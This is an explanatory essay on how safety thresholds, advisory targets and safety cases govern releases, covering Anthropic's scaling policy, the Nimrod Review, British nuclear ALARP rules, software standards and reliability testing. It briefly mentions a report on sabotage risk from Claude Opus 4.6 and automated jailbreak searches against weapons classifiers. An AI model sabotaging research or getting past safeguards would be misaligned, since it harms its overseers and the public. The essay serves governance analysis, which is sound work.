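Karnofsky describes two thresholds in Anthropic's old policy that would have had especially serious consequences for the company if it had declared them crossed. One concerned models that could give substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme, and the other models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Declaring either one crossed would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down unless it had much stronger protections, which Karnofsky doesn't think it could have built in time. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities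 and that safeguards were on track.

The evidence is rarely clear enough to help staff resist this pressure. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its models gave little help to amateurs trying to make chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky writes that nine months later, after much work, including a randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. When the evidence is this unclear, a reasonable person could decide either way on whether a model has crossed the threshold. Declaring that it has would immediately and severely damage the company, with uncertain benefit to the public. Even honest staff may then lean towards "not yet", and outsiders would learn only that the model is below the threshold.

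Something similar happened with a lower threshold for automating AI research. In a note dated 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, rather than relying on the threshold alone.

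Karnofsky argues that a company will describe its risks more honestly if the description doesn't trigger a penalty it considers unreasonable. This is plausible, though his evidence is limited. He reports pressure rather than a known false result, since he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. He had also been pushing for about a year to change the policy he criticises.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, writing for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund largely accept the company's reasons for the change but see a possible drawback. A pause would credibly signal that a company thinks the danger is serious. They expect a much weaker reaction if the company instead publishes a report that admits the risk is unacceptably high and explains why it is going ahead.

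Supporters of gates can also answer that an outside evaluator, rather than the company, should declare when the threshold has been crossed. The evaluator would still face lobbying but would not lose money if the release stopped. This seems to be the better remedy where such an evaluator exists and can see the evidence. Where the company judges itself, Karnofsky's argument is quite strong, because a gate blocks nothing and hides the risk if nobody will admit that the threshold has been crossed.

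### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Karnofsky still wants something to push a company to improve, and he thinks a target that is "ambitious but achievable" does this best. He compares it to running 5 kilometres, which he does faster when trying to beat his own record than when trying to beat the world record.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap applies this idea. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls the entries "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" and says that they are not hard commitments. Its Risk Reports must discuss any failure to meet them. The goals are slightly different from the ambulance service's target for false alarms, because they concern the company's safety work in general and are not attached to the release of one model. By late November 2026, the log kept by Anthropic (2026) recorded these results:

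| Goal | Original target date | Result, as Anthropic graded it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Launch ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed, in an update dated 2 April |
| Finish the first phase of a project on extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
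| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Fulfilled, in an update dated 8 July |
| Check systematically that Claude's training and behaviour follow its published constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, partly unfinished |
| Find weaknesses in its own safeguards better than outsiders can | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

The last of these is the best example of a demanding target that the company met. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would match or exceed the outsiders' combined abilities. The goal covered the classifiers that screen for content about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic was only moderately confident of success, and planned to judge the result with a report on whether its own findings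 were "more substantial in aggregate" than the outsiders'.

*Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of goals it has finished or changed, describes how the company compared an automated system it had built with the bounties it had run against its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. Across 8 questions and 3 generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human bounties had taken weeks to months.

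This is an impressive result, and it came almost three months early. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison, scored it, and declared success. Williams and Freund had warned in the spring that the company would be "grading its own homework". The test also differs a little from the goal, because it covers biological weapons but not chemical ones. And beating the best submission on each question doesn't show that the system found as many different weaknesses as the outsiders did together, which would be another sensible meaning of "in aggregate". Anthropic promised a fuller account later.

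It is also hard to know how much of the work happened because of the target. Karnofsky's best evidence comes from the old policy. He believes Anthropic would never have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without that policy, because many busy teams had to cooperate on something that was not their priority. He thinks most of the pressure came from everyone knowing the company had publicly declared the goal. But that goal was attached to a gate, so a supporter of gates can reasonably argue that the threat of a delayed model also helped.

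The other results show how flexibility can help and how a company can abuse it. Anthropic postponed the security project because it thought the same people could do more good on basic security improvements, which is the kind of correction Karnofsky wants to allow. The retired goal is harder to assess. One part was a regular check of training data, which Anthropic dropped because it had found nothing that existing reviews missed. This may have been sensible, but an outsider can't tell whether the data were fine or the check was weak. Anthropic also admitted that it had tested its arguments about Claude's alignment less extensively than it had intended, but it did not describe any of the six goals as missed.

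### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, killing all fourteen people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The safety case that BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005 should have identified this danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, published the Nimrod Review in 2009. He found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years, so writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the ministry. The ministry's team later rated the fire risk from the hot pipe as "tolerable". Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety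 case would have prevented the accident.

The Nimrod safety case was supposed to bring all the evidence together, but it gave false reassurance, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on judgement. The critic Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that an AI company can always write a safety case that convinces itself if it wants to badly enough.

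A simple gate might have helped. If the ministry had refused to accept the safety case while any hazard was open or unclassified, somebody would have had to look at those hazards. But the same team could have cleared this gate by rating more hazards "tolerable", as it did with the pipe. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter safety cases, written by people who knew the aircraft, and an independent regulator for military aviation, which Britain set up in 2010. He did not recommend replacing safety cases with numerical limits.

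Defenders of safety cases likewise reply that somebody should have the job of challenging the judgement. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, explained in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, so she suggested trying to show that it is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby build this into the method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They ask reviewers to search for "defeaters", or reasons why a step in the argument might be false, and to record how each was resolved. For the Nimrod, one obvious defeater would have been that fuel could reach the pipe.

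Formal independence isn't enough, however. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the defence company acting as independent adviser to the Nimrod project, had signed off the work without checking it properly. A useful challenger needs time, access to the evidence, and no reason to fear disappointing the client.

Anthropic's policy has some of these protections. External reviewers of its Risk Reports may not have a financial interest in the company, they see a nearly complete version, and they may publish their disagreements. One such review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), questioned survey evidence in the February report because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. It also said that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

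But the policy requires an external review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the company has removed important information from the public report, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, asks for one. A separate, roughly annual outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right, and an organisation can follow every procedure and still produce a safety case as flawed as the Nimrod's. An external reviewer also cannot stop a release. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy normally make the final decision, and they can go ahead even if the reviewer has publicly said their argument is wrong.

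## The case for combining a hard limit with a softer objective

American nuclear regulators kept their binding rules separate from their safety goals, while British regulators put a gate and a target on the same scale. For each kind of risk, the British regulators set a limit above which a plant should not normally run, and a much lower objective below which inspectors stop asking for improvements. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the next improvement would cost far too much for what it achieves.

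Supporters of combining a hard gate with an advisory target think the combination fixes a weakness in each. Once a developer has passed a gate, the gate gives it no reason to make the system safer. A developer that faces only a target can miss it by any distance and still ask for approval. With both in place, a bad enough result blocks the release, and a developer with a merely adequate result still has to look for improvements.

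### Tolerable and acceptable risks

The British scheme grew out of a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power workers and the public should have to tolerate. HSE (1988) did so in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, revised it in 1992, and extended the approach to all industries in 2001. It divides risks into three regions:

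| Region | Worker's yearly risk of death | Yearly risk of death for a member of the public | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity stops, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
| Tolerable | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | The operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
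| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Inspectors do not press for further reductions |

HSE calls a risk "tolerable" if people will live with it for the sake of some benefit and can trust somebody to control it. It set the limit for the public ten times lower than the limit for workers because the risk is imposed on the public for the good of society as a whole.

The limit applies to each person separately, so an operator cannot use the electricity a plant supplies to millions of people to justify a 1 in 1,000 risk to a family living beside it. This answers the objection that a good average can hide a bad failure. Inside the tolerable region, however, the operator may weigh costs against benefits, so it doesn't have to keep spending to reduce risks that are already small.

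### How much the operator has to spend

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually express this as keeping risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance for its inspectors, says that an operator should start by following accepted good practice in engineering and management. Often that is enough. Where good practice is unclear or doesn't fully apply, the operator must keep adding safety measures until it can show that the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to the reduction in risk.

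Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant, and each has a 5 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in an accident there. This risk is in the tolerable region, at half the limit. Over the plant's remaining 40 years, accidents would kill two of these people on average. A second cooling system would halve the risk and so prevent one death. If the operator values preventing a death at £2 million, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify spending up to £2 million on the system.

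The operator can refuse a safety measure only if the cost is *grossly* disproportionate to the benefit, so it must be willing to spend more than the benefit is worth. HSE told the Sizewell B inquiry that it would multiply the benefit by about 2 for low risks to the public and by 10 for high ones. At a multiple of 10, the operator would have to install the cooling system unless it cost more than £20 million. The multiple shrinks as the risk approaches the objective, so the amount the operator must be willing to spend falls gradually instead of dropping to zero as soon as the plant is inside the limit.

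The operator also carries the burden of proof. To go without the cooling system, it has to show the inspector that the system is not worth buying.

### Basic Safety Levels and Basic Safety Objectives

ONR translates these regions into numbers for nuclear sites. Its 2014 principles contain nine numerical targets, each with a Basic Safety Level that serves as the limit and a Basic Safety Objective. Some targets cover radiation doses, measured in millisieverts. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, nearly all from natural sources and medical procedures.

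| Risk | Basic Safety Level | Basic Safety Objective | Is the Basic Safety Level a legal limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly dose to a radiation worker in normal operation | 20 millisieverts | 1 millisievert | Yes |
| Yearly dose to a person off the site in normal operation | 1 millisievert | 0.02 millisieverts | Yes |
| Yearly chance that an accident kills a given person off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | No |
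| Yearly chance of an accident that gives somebody off the site more than 1,000 millisieverts | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | No |
| Yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | No |

Only the two dose limits for normal operation are law. The objectives are regulatory policy, and so are all the levels for accidents, which are what most people worry about. In its 2026 draft of a new edition of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, ONR states that its risk framework has "no legal status" and does not in itself justify any particular action.

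ONR expects a new plant to meet the Basic Safety Levels. It treats old plants more leniently, since they may predate current standards. If an old plant exceeds one of the accident levels, it may keep running only if the operator can show that there is no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk in the short term. ONR also expects a plan to reduce the risk as soon as reasonably practicable. If the operator can't provide these, ONR considers shutting down the plant or restricting its operation.

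An accident level is therefore close to a hard gate for a new plant and more like a gate with a waiver procedure for an old one. It has force mainly because operating a nuclear installation requires a licence from ONR, and the licence requires an adequate safety case. The same numbers would have much less force if a company published them about itself and had no licence to lose.

When a plant reaches an objective, inspectors stop pressing for improvements, but the operator's legal duty continues, so it should still adopt a cheap improvement if it finds one. An operator may also stop short of the objective if every remaining measure would be grossly expensive for the risk it removes.

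### Graded demands in software standards

Software developers can rarely calculate a risk of death to compare with a limit like ONR's. The main software standards instead combine firm and flexible requirements by grading tasks according to how easily developers may skip them.

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for electronic safety systems, such as the controls that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency. Engineers assign each safety function a level from 1 to 4. For a function that is rarely needed, level 1 means it should fail less than once in every 10 times it is needed, and level 4 less than once in 10,000. The 2010 edition grades dozens of software techniques for each level. One technique is testing that shows each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. DO-178C requires this testing for the most critical aircraft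 software, while IEC 61508 lists it as "recommended" at levels 1 to 3 and "highly recommended" at level 4.

UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, covers products that operate without human supervision, such as driverless cars. The developer writes a safety case, and UL provides a long list of prompts, or topics that the case should deal with. It grades the prompts too:

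| Standard | Grade | When the developer may deviate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IEC 61508 | Highly recommended | If it records its reasons during safety planning and agrees them with the assessor |
| IEC 61508 | Recommended | More freely, as long as the techniques it does use are adequate together |
| IEC 61508 | Not recommended | It may use the technique if it records its reasons and agrees them with the assessor |
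| UL 4600 | Mandatory | Never |
| UL 4600 | Required | Only if the prompt cannot apply to the product |
| UL 4600 | Highly recommended | If it gives a good reason |
| UL 4600 | Recommended | Freely |

Under IEC 61508, a "highly recommended" technique is quite close to a gate. If the assessor doesn't accept the developer's reasons for leaving out such a technique, the developer can't show conformity, and many customers won't buy safety equipment that doesn't conform. Using the technique is often easier than arguing about it. The standard also requires developers to justify using methods its writers distrusted, such as artificial intelligence for fault correction, which is "not recommended" at levels 2 to 4.

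The "mandatory" prompts in UL 4600 require only that the safety case address each topic. UL sets no pass mark for the product's performance and no acceptable level of risk. The developer of a driverless car chooses both, and an independent assessor checks whether the evidence supports the argument. A clear and honest argument for a rather low standard of driving could therefore satisfy UL 4600, although a regulator might still reject it.

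Carmakers have their own standards, including ISO 26262 for malfunctions, such as a software bug that disables the brakes, and ISO 21448 for equipment that works as designed but isn't good enough, such as a camera that cannot see into low sun. Neither covers systems that learn from data in much detail. A pedestrian detector may overlook people in wheelchairs because few of them appeared in its training images, even though its code has no bugs.

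ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 to fill this gap. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. The developer must define safety requirements for the AI component and for its training and test data, then argue from evidence that the component meets them. The developer must also keep checking the component's performance once cars are on the road. ISO leaves the developer to decide how many missed pedestrians are acceptable.

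Few companies seem to have built this into their release procedures yet. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) drew on twelve interviews with researchers and people in the industry for their master's thesis, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*. Some interviewees knew the specification, but companies largely lacked formal procedures for following it. The study is too small to show how common the problem is, but it gives a good reason not to leave the checks until the end. A team that finds a gap in its training data late may have to collect new data, retrain the model and repeat all its tests, which is more work than rewriting some code to fix a bug.

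### Error budgets

*Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones, Petoff and colleagues, 2016) describes a scheme used by Google's engineers in which a target becomes a gate once a service has missed it. The scheme resolves a long-standing conflict between developers, who want to release new features quickly, and operations engineers, who know that changes cause most outages.

The two groups agree on a target for availability, say 99.9% over 30 days. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the service may be down for 0.1% of that, or 43.2 minutes. This is the error budget. Developers may release as often as they like while some of it remains. Once it has run out, releases stop until the service is back within its target. A bad month might look like this:

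| Day | Event | Minutes of failure | Budget left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | Database fault | 12 | 31.2 |
| 11 | Faulty release | 20 | 11.2 |
| 17 | Network fault | 9 | 2.2 |
| 18 | Faulty release | 6 | −3.8 |

Releases stop on day 18. If the team counts only the latest 30 days, the database fault drops out of the total on day 33. The service then has 8.2 minutes of its error budget left, and releases can start again. The example policy in *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018), a companion volume, exempts security patches and the most urgent fixes, because a freeze that blocked repairs would prolong the problem. It refers disputes to the company's chief technology officer.

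This scheme is attractive because nobody has to argue about whether a particular release is too risky. On day 17, with 2.2 minutes left, the developers themselves have good reason to test the next release more carefully, because a failure will hold up everything else they want to ship.

An error budget transfers badly to systems that can kill people. It suits outages because they are frequent enough to count every month and most do little lasting harm. An ambulance service could not decently accept a few missed cardiac arrests a month in exchange for faster releases. A release freeze also leaves the faulty version running unless somebody withdraws it. An error budget would make more sense for warning signs that appear before anyone gets hurt, such as calls that the software rated as doubtful and a nurse had to upgrade. If these exceeded the budget, the service could stop new releases while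 it investigated.

### Risk thresholds behind capability thresholds

AI companies mostly set gates on what a model can do, because they can test its capabilities more easily than they can estimate the harm it will cause. But a dangerous capability matters because of the harm it may lead to, and a company that considers only capabilities may never decide how much harm it is prepared to risk. Koessler and colleagues propose combining capability thresholds with a risk threshold. A company would first decide what level of risk is too high, then use that threshold to help set its capability thresholds and the safeguards each one calls for. When a model was ready, the company would rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

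To get from one kind of threshold to the other, the company needs a risk model, which traces the steps from an ability to a harm. Here is a very simple one with invented numbers. Suppose a company decides that an AI model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a terrorist attack that kills over a thousand people. It estimates that 50 groups seriously attempt such an attack each year, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The total chance is then about 5 in 10,000 a year. If the AI model multiplied every group's chance of success by *k*, it would add:

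added risk = 0.0005 × (*k* − 1)

This stays within 0.0001 if *k* is no more than 1.2. The company could therefore set its capability threshold at a 20% improvement in a group's chances. With safeguards that removed 95% of the added risk, it could release models with *k* as high as 5.

But if 500 groups make serious attempts each year, the highest permissible *k* without safeguards falls from 1.2 to 1.02. A company probably could not know the number of groups accurately enough to rule this out, which is why Koessler and colleagues would not set capability thresholds by formula alone.

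Koessler and colleagues still see advantages in setting a risk threshold. A company that has stated its acceptable risk in advance will find it harder to decide, after seeing the results, that the risk is fine. It can also replace a safeguard that turns out to be useless, because it has committed to a level of risk rather than to particular safeguards. But a risk threshold gives staff a reason to produce low estimates. In the example, an analyst who wanted to release a model could assume fewer terrorists. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators have more right than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear, as HSE did in Britain.

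Companies have since adopted much of the structure but not the numerical risk threshold. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes how the Forum's members, which include Google, Meta and OpenAI, apply a capability threshold and then a second threshold for whether safeguards have reduced the risk enough to release the model or train it further. A risk threshold would fit at this second step, but the tests that the Forum quotes are stated in words, not numbers. Amazon, for example, evaluates whether safeguards "appropriately mitigate the risks". The Forum explains that most estimates of AI risk are still qualitative and that even the numerical ones often come from asking experts.

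The two thresholds also lack anything like the British objective. They can stop a release, but once a company has judged the risk acceptable, neither requires it to look for further reductions it could easily make.

### A limit and an objective for the ambulance software

The ambulance service could adopt the British scheme without much difficulty. For missed emergencies, it would keep its 1% gate as the limit, with the same 95% confidence rule, and add an objective of 0.1%. For false alarms, it would keep the old 10% target as the objective and add a limit of 20%, so software that flags every call would now fail.

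The second version of the software missed 3 emergencies in 1,000 and had a false-alarm rate of 14%. Both results are within their limits, but neither meets its objective. The medical director can approve this version only after the developer has shown her what further improvements it could make and what they would require.

The service handles about 26,000 emergencies a year, so the software would miss roughly 78 of them. Suppose that one miss in fifty costs a life, and that the service values preventing a death at £2 million. Avoiding one miss is then worth £40,000. The developer presents three measures:

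| Measure | Yearly cost | Misses avoided per year | Value of avoiding them | Cost divided by value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrain the software on more recorded calls | £60,000 | 26 | £1,040,000 | 0.06 |
| Have a nurse listen live to calls just below the cutoff | £1.6 million | 20 | £800,000 | 2 |
| Build a separate model for each regional accent | £2 million | 1 | £40,000 | 50 |

The service should pay for the retraining. Hiring the nurse would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis because it costs twice as much as preventing the misses is worth. But under the British test, a cost of twice the benefit is probably not grossly disproportionate, so the service hires her. It can leave out the accent models, which cost fifty times what they are worth. Together, the software and the nurse miss about 32 emergencies a year, or 0.12%. That is still slightly above the objective, but the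 director can approve the release because no reasonable measure remains.

The developer could also lower the cutoff again, which takes almost no work. But if this raised false alarms to 22%, the version would exceed the new limit, and the director could not accept it no matter how many emergencies it caught.

Many of these figures are guesses. If only one miss in two hundred causes a death, hiring the nurse costs eight times the benefit, and the service could reasonably refuse to hire her. A developer who would have to pay for the nurse will prefer the lower estimate. The service should therefore decide how much it would pay to prevent a miss before it knows which measures this would require, just as it fixed the 1% limit before the test. It should also apply the limit separately to callers who struggle with the language, since the British limit protects each person rather than the average.

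### Does everything drift to the limit?

A developer that can release its software with a miss rate of 0.9% may see little reason to pay to reduce it to 0.1%. Critics of limits therefore expect most systems to only just meet them. The nurses' manager would then have to plan for a miss rate of nearly 1% every week, however low the objective was.

In Britain, an operator who did this would often break the law, because the duty to reduce risk still applies once the limit is met. ONR also warns its inspectors about operators who justify a short period of higher risk and then keep extending it because repairs aren't finished. Its draft principles add that operators should not rely only on numerical estimates or on averaging the risk over a longer period.

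Critics of British nuclear regulation complain about drift in the other direction. A government taskforce argues in the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) that the duty to reduce risk sometimes works as a "ratchet", requiring ever lower doses even when the benefit is negligible. The objectives are officially meant only to tell inspectors when to stop, but the taskforce found that both operators and inspectors treat them as real targets. EDF Energy adopts the regulator's numerical targets as its own design objectives in its safety report for the UK EPR, the reactor type being built at Hinkley Point. In 2006 the regulator lowered its dose objectives because average doses in the industry had fallen, although its estimates of the risk had hardly changed. Operators who did better than required therefore helped make the next objective stricter.

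The objective for people living near a site became 0.02 millisieverts a year, the dose that corresponds to a one-in-a-million yearly risk of fatal cancer. Radiation experts assume a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert, or 1,000 millisieverts. A passenger on one transatlantic flight receives about four times the yearly objective.

The taskforce wanted nuclear projects to be cheaper and faster, so it had reason to emphasise the costs of caution. But its evidence makes it hard to claim that operators given a limit and a lower objective will always do the bare minimum. The evidence is strongest for doses in normal operation, which operators can measure. It is harder to know whether accident risks fell in the same way, because engineers can only calculate them. British operators also face inspectors who can close their plants, and without those inspectors the objectives might have had little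 effect.

The UK government has started to loosen the ratchet. In March 2026 it promised Parliament an independent panel to review how regulators interpret the tolerability of risk. In July ONR (2026) proposed to rename the objectives "regulatory focus levels" and stated that they "are not targets for dutyholders" (the operators). It also proposed to raise the level for people off the site from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts, partly because such small doses are hard to measure accurately. Assuming a risk of 5% per sievert, the new level corresponds to a yearly risk of 5 in a million, five times HSE's figure for a broadly acceptable risk. The legal limit stays at 1 millisievert. ONR planned to publish the final principles by the end of 2026 and to update the risk framework after the panel reported.

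The taskforce also wants ministers to direct ONR to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as low enough, unless there are strong reasons not to. An operator could then normally stop reducing risk once it met the objective. This seems sensible for doses, which operators can measure. It is riskier for accidents, because a calculation that puts a plant safely below the objective may be wrong by a factor of ten, and the operator would have much less reason to make cheap improvements as a precaution.

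Error budgets are meant to encourage drift towards the limit. Google's engineers regard a service that is far more reliable than its target as a sign that developers could have released features faster. They deliberately shut down one internal system, Chubby, in any quarter when it had failed too little, because other teams had begun to rely on it never failing. Developers of safety-critical systems who adopt error budgets should be careful not to treat extra reliability as a missed chance to release faster.

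For frontier AI, a bigger danger is that the limit will move. Many developers consider a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what other available systems already pose. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this can lead to "risk creep". Suppose each company may release a model that improves an attacker's chances of success by up to 20% over the best model already available. After ten releases that each add the full 20%, the attacker's chances are about six times their starting level (1.2<sup>10</sup> ≈ 6.2), although every company has stayed within its limit.

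A fixed baseline prevents this. According to the Forum, in mid-2025 Anthropic compared the risk of its models before safeguards with a 2023 baseline, while Meta looked for "net new" outcomes that existing tools could not enable. However, a fixed baseline may require a careful company to hold back a model even though a less careful rival has already released something just as dangerous, in which case the delay protects hardly anyone. AI developers could make both comparisons, as the FDA asks medical device makers to do, and still base their release decisions on marginal risk. Even if the fixed comparison were only an advisory target, companies that had to publish it could not treat a sixfold increase in risk as ten small ones.

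## Whether a threshold can be measured well enough to block a release

A release gate can stop unsafe systems only if its test can tell them from safe ones. If the gate compares a new model with a baseline, the developer must be able to measure both. An ordinary test is enough when the failure is a missed emergency call, but no feasible test is enough when the failure is a plane crash. For some of the dangers that AI developers worry about, it isn't clear what to count.

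### What a clean test proves

The simplest test allows no failures at all. Suppose the ambulance software misses a share *p* of emergencies, and that its result on one call tells us nothing about its result on the next. It catches a single emergency with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* emergencies in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%, the service needs a test so long that software missing exactly 1% would get through it at most 5% of the time:

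0.99<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1, so the software has to handle 299 emergencies without a miss. For any threshold *p* and confidence level *C*, the number of failure-free trials is

*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

rounded up. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is about −3. At 95% confidence the answer is therefore roughly 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A limit ten times as strict needs ten times as many trials, so the service's 0.1% objective would take 2,995 emergencies.

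These numbers are manageable for a service that handles 500 emergencies a week, but they apply to each gate separately. If callers who struggle with the language have their own 1% gate, that gate requires 299 emergencies from those callers. They account for one emergency in twenty, so the service has to record about 6,000 emergency calls, which takes twelve weeks. For a group that accounts for one emergency in a hundred, it would take more than a year.

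### How often good software fails

A test with no room for error is hard on good software. If the true miss rate is 0.5%, half of what the service permits, the software gets through 299 emergencies only about 22% of the time (0.995<sup>299</sup>). Even software that misses one emergency in a thousand fails about a quarter of the time. A longer test can allow a few misses and still give 95% confidence, and it treats good software much better:

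| Emergencies in the test | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% | Over 99% |
| 5,000 | 38 | 99% | Almost 100% |

Software with a true miss rate of 1% has at most a 5% chance of passing any of these tests. The extra calls therefore protect the developer, and callers benefit only indirectly, by getting good software sooner. This affects who should pay for the extra calls. A service that pays for its own testing may be tempted to stop at 299 calls, and then good developers will fail through bad luck and conclude that the gate is arbitrary.

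Adding gates makes a safe system more likely to fail at least one by chance. If it has a 95% chance of passing each of twenty independent gates, it has only about a 36% chance of passing them all (0.95<sup>20</sup>). It would need about a 99.7% chance at each gate to have a 95% chance overall. Gates that use the same test calls are not fully independent, since an unlucky batch of calls can cause several failures at once, so the real chance of passing them all is probably between 36% and 95%. An organisation with many gates should calculate this chance before it sets the size of its tests, or it will regularly need to grant waivers to safe systems.

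### Failures too rare to wait for

Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be so rare that the rule of three requires an impractical amount of testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One such computer would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 of them at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, which would be far too little evidence for a reliable estimate.

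Fixing bugs as they are found and extrapolating from the improvement can still take too long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough for an aircraft. Because rarer bugs take longer to find, finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years.

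Engineers can't assume that a redundant, separately written program will fail independently of the first. If it did, two programs that each fail on one input in 10,000 would fail together on only one in 100 million. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one program fail is more likely to make the second fail too. For example, a caller who whispers because there is a burglar in the house might well cause failures in two speech models built by different companies.

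Littlewood and Strigini also ask what somebody should believe after a long run without failures. Their answer depends on what she believed before. If she started with no opinion at all, software that has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing has this chance of lasting another *t* hours:

chance of lasting another *t* hours = *t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the software has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only about a 0.1% chance of running a million. Someone who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only 1,000, has to be more or less convinced that the software is that reliable before the test begins.

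She might base that conviction on the developer's record, but Littlewood and Strigini show that a record adds less than people expect. On similar assumptions, if all *n* of a company's earlier systems succeeded, the chance that the next one will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Even a perfect record of eight successes leaves a one-in-ten chance that the company's next aircraft computer won't be reliable enough.

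They don't think this makes strict requirements meaningless. At one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for thirty years has about a 10% chance of one such failure, and passengers could reasonably ask for that level of safety. Developers may even achieve it, but they can't prove it by testing before the first passengers board, which is why DO-178C gates the development process and sets no failure rate.

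Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. An emergency shutdown system in a chemical plant is one example. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands, the strictest level in IEC 61508, engineers would need to run about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, which would take about three weeks at a minute each. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He worries that standards will omit such measurements because they aren't always practical, and that developers who merely follow a standard will then miss chances to reduce risk.

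### What driverless fleets have shown

Fatal car crashes are much more common than catastrophic airliner failures, but they are still too rare to count before a release. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. The death rate for American drivers was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

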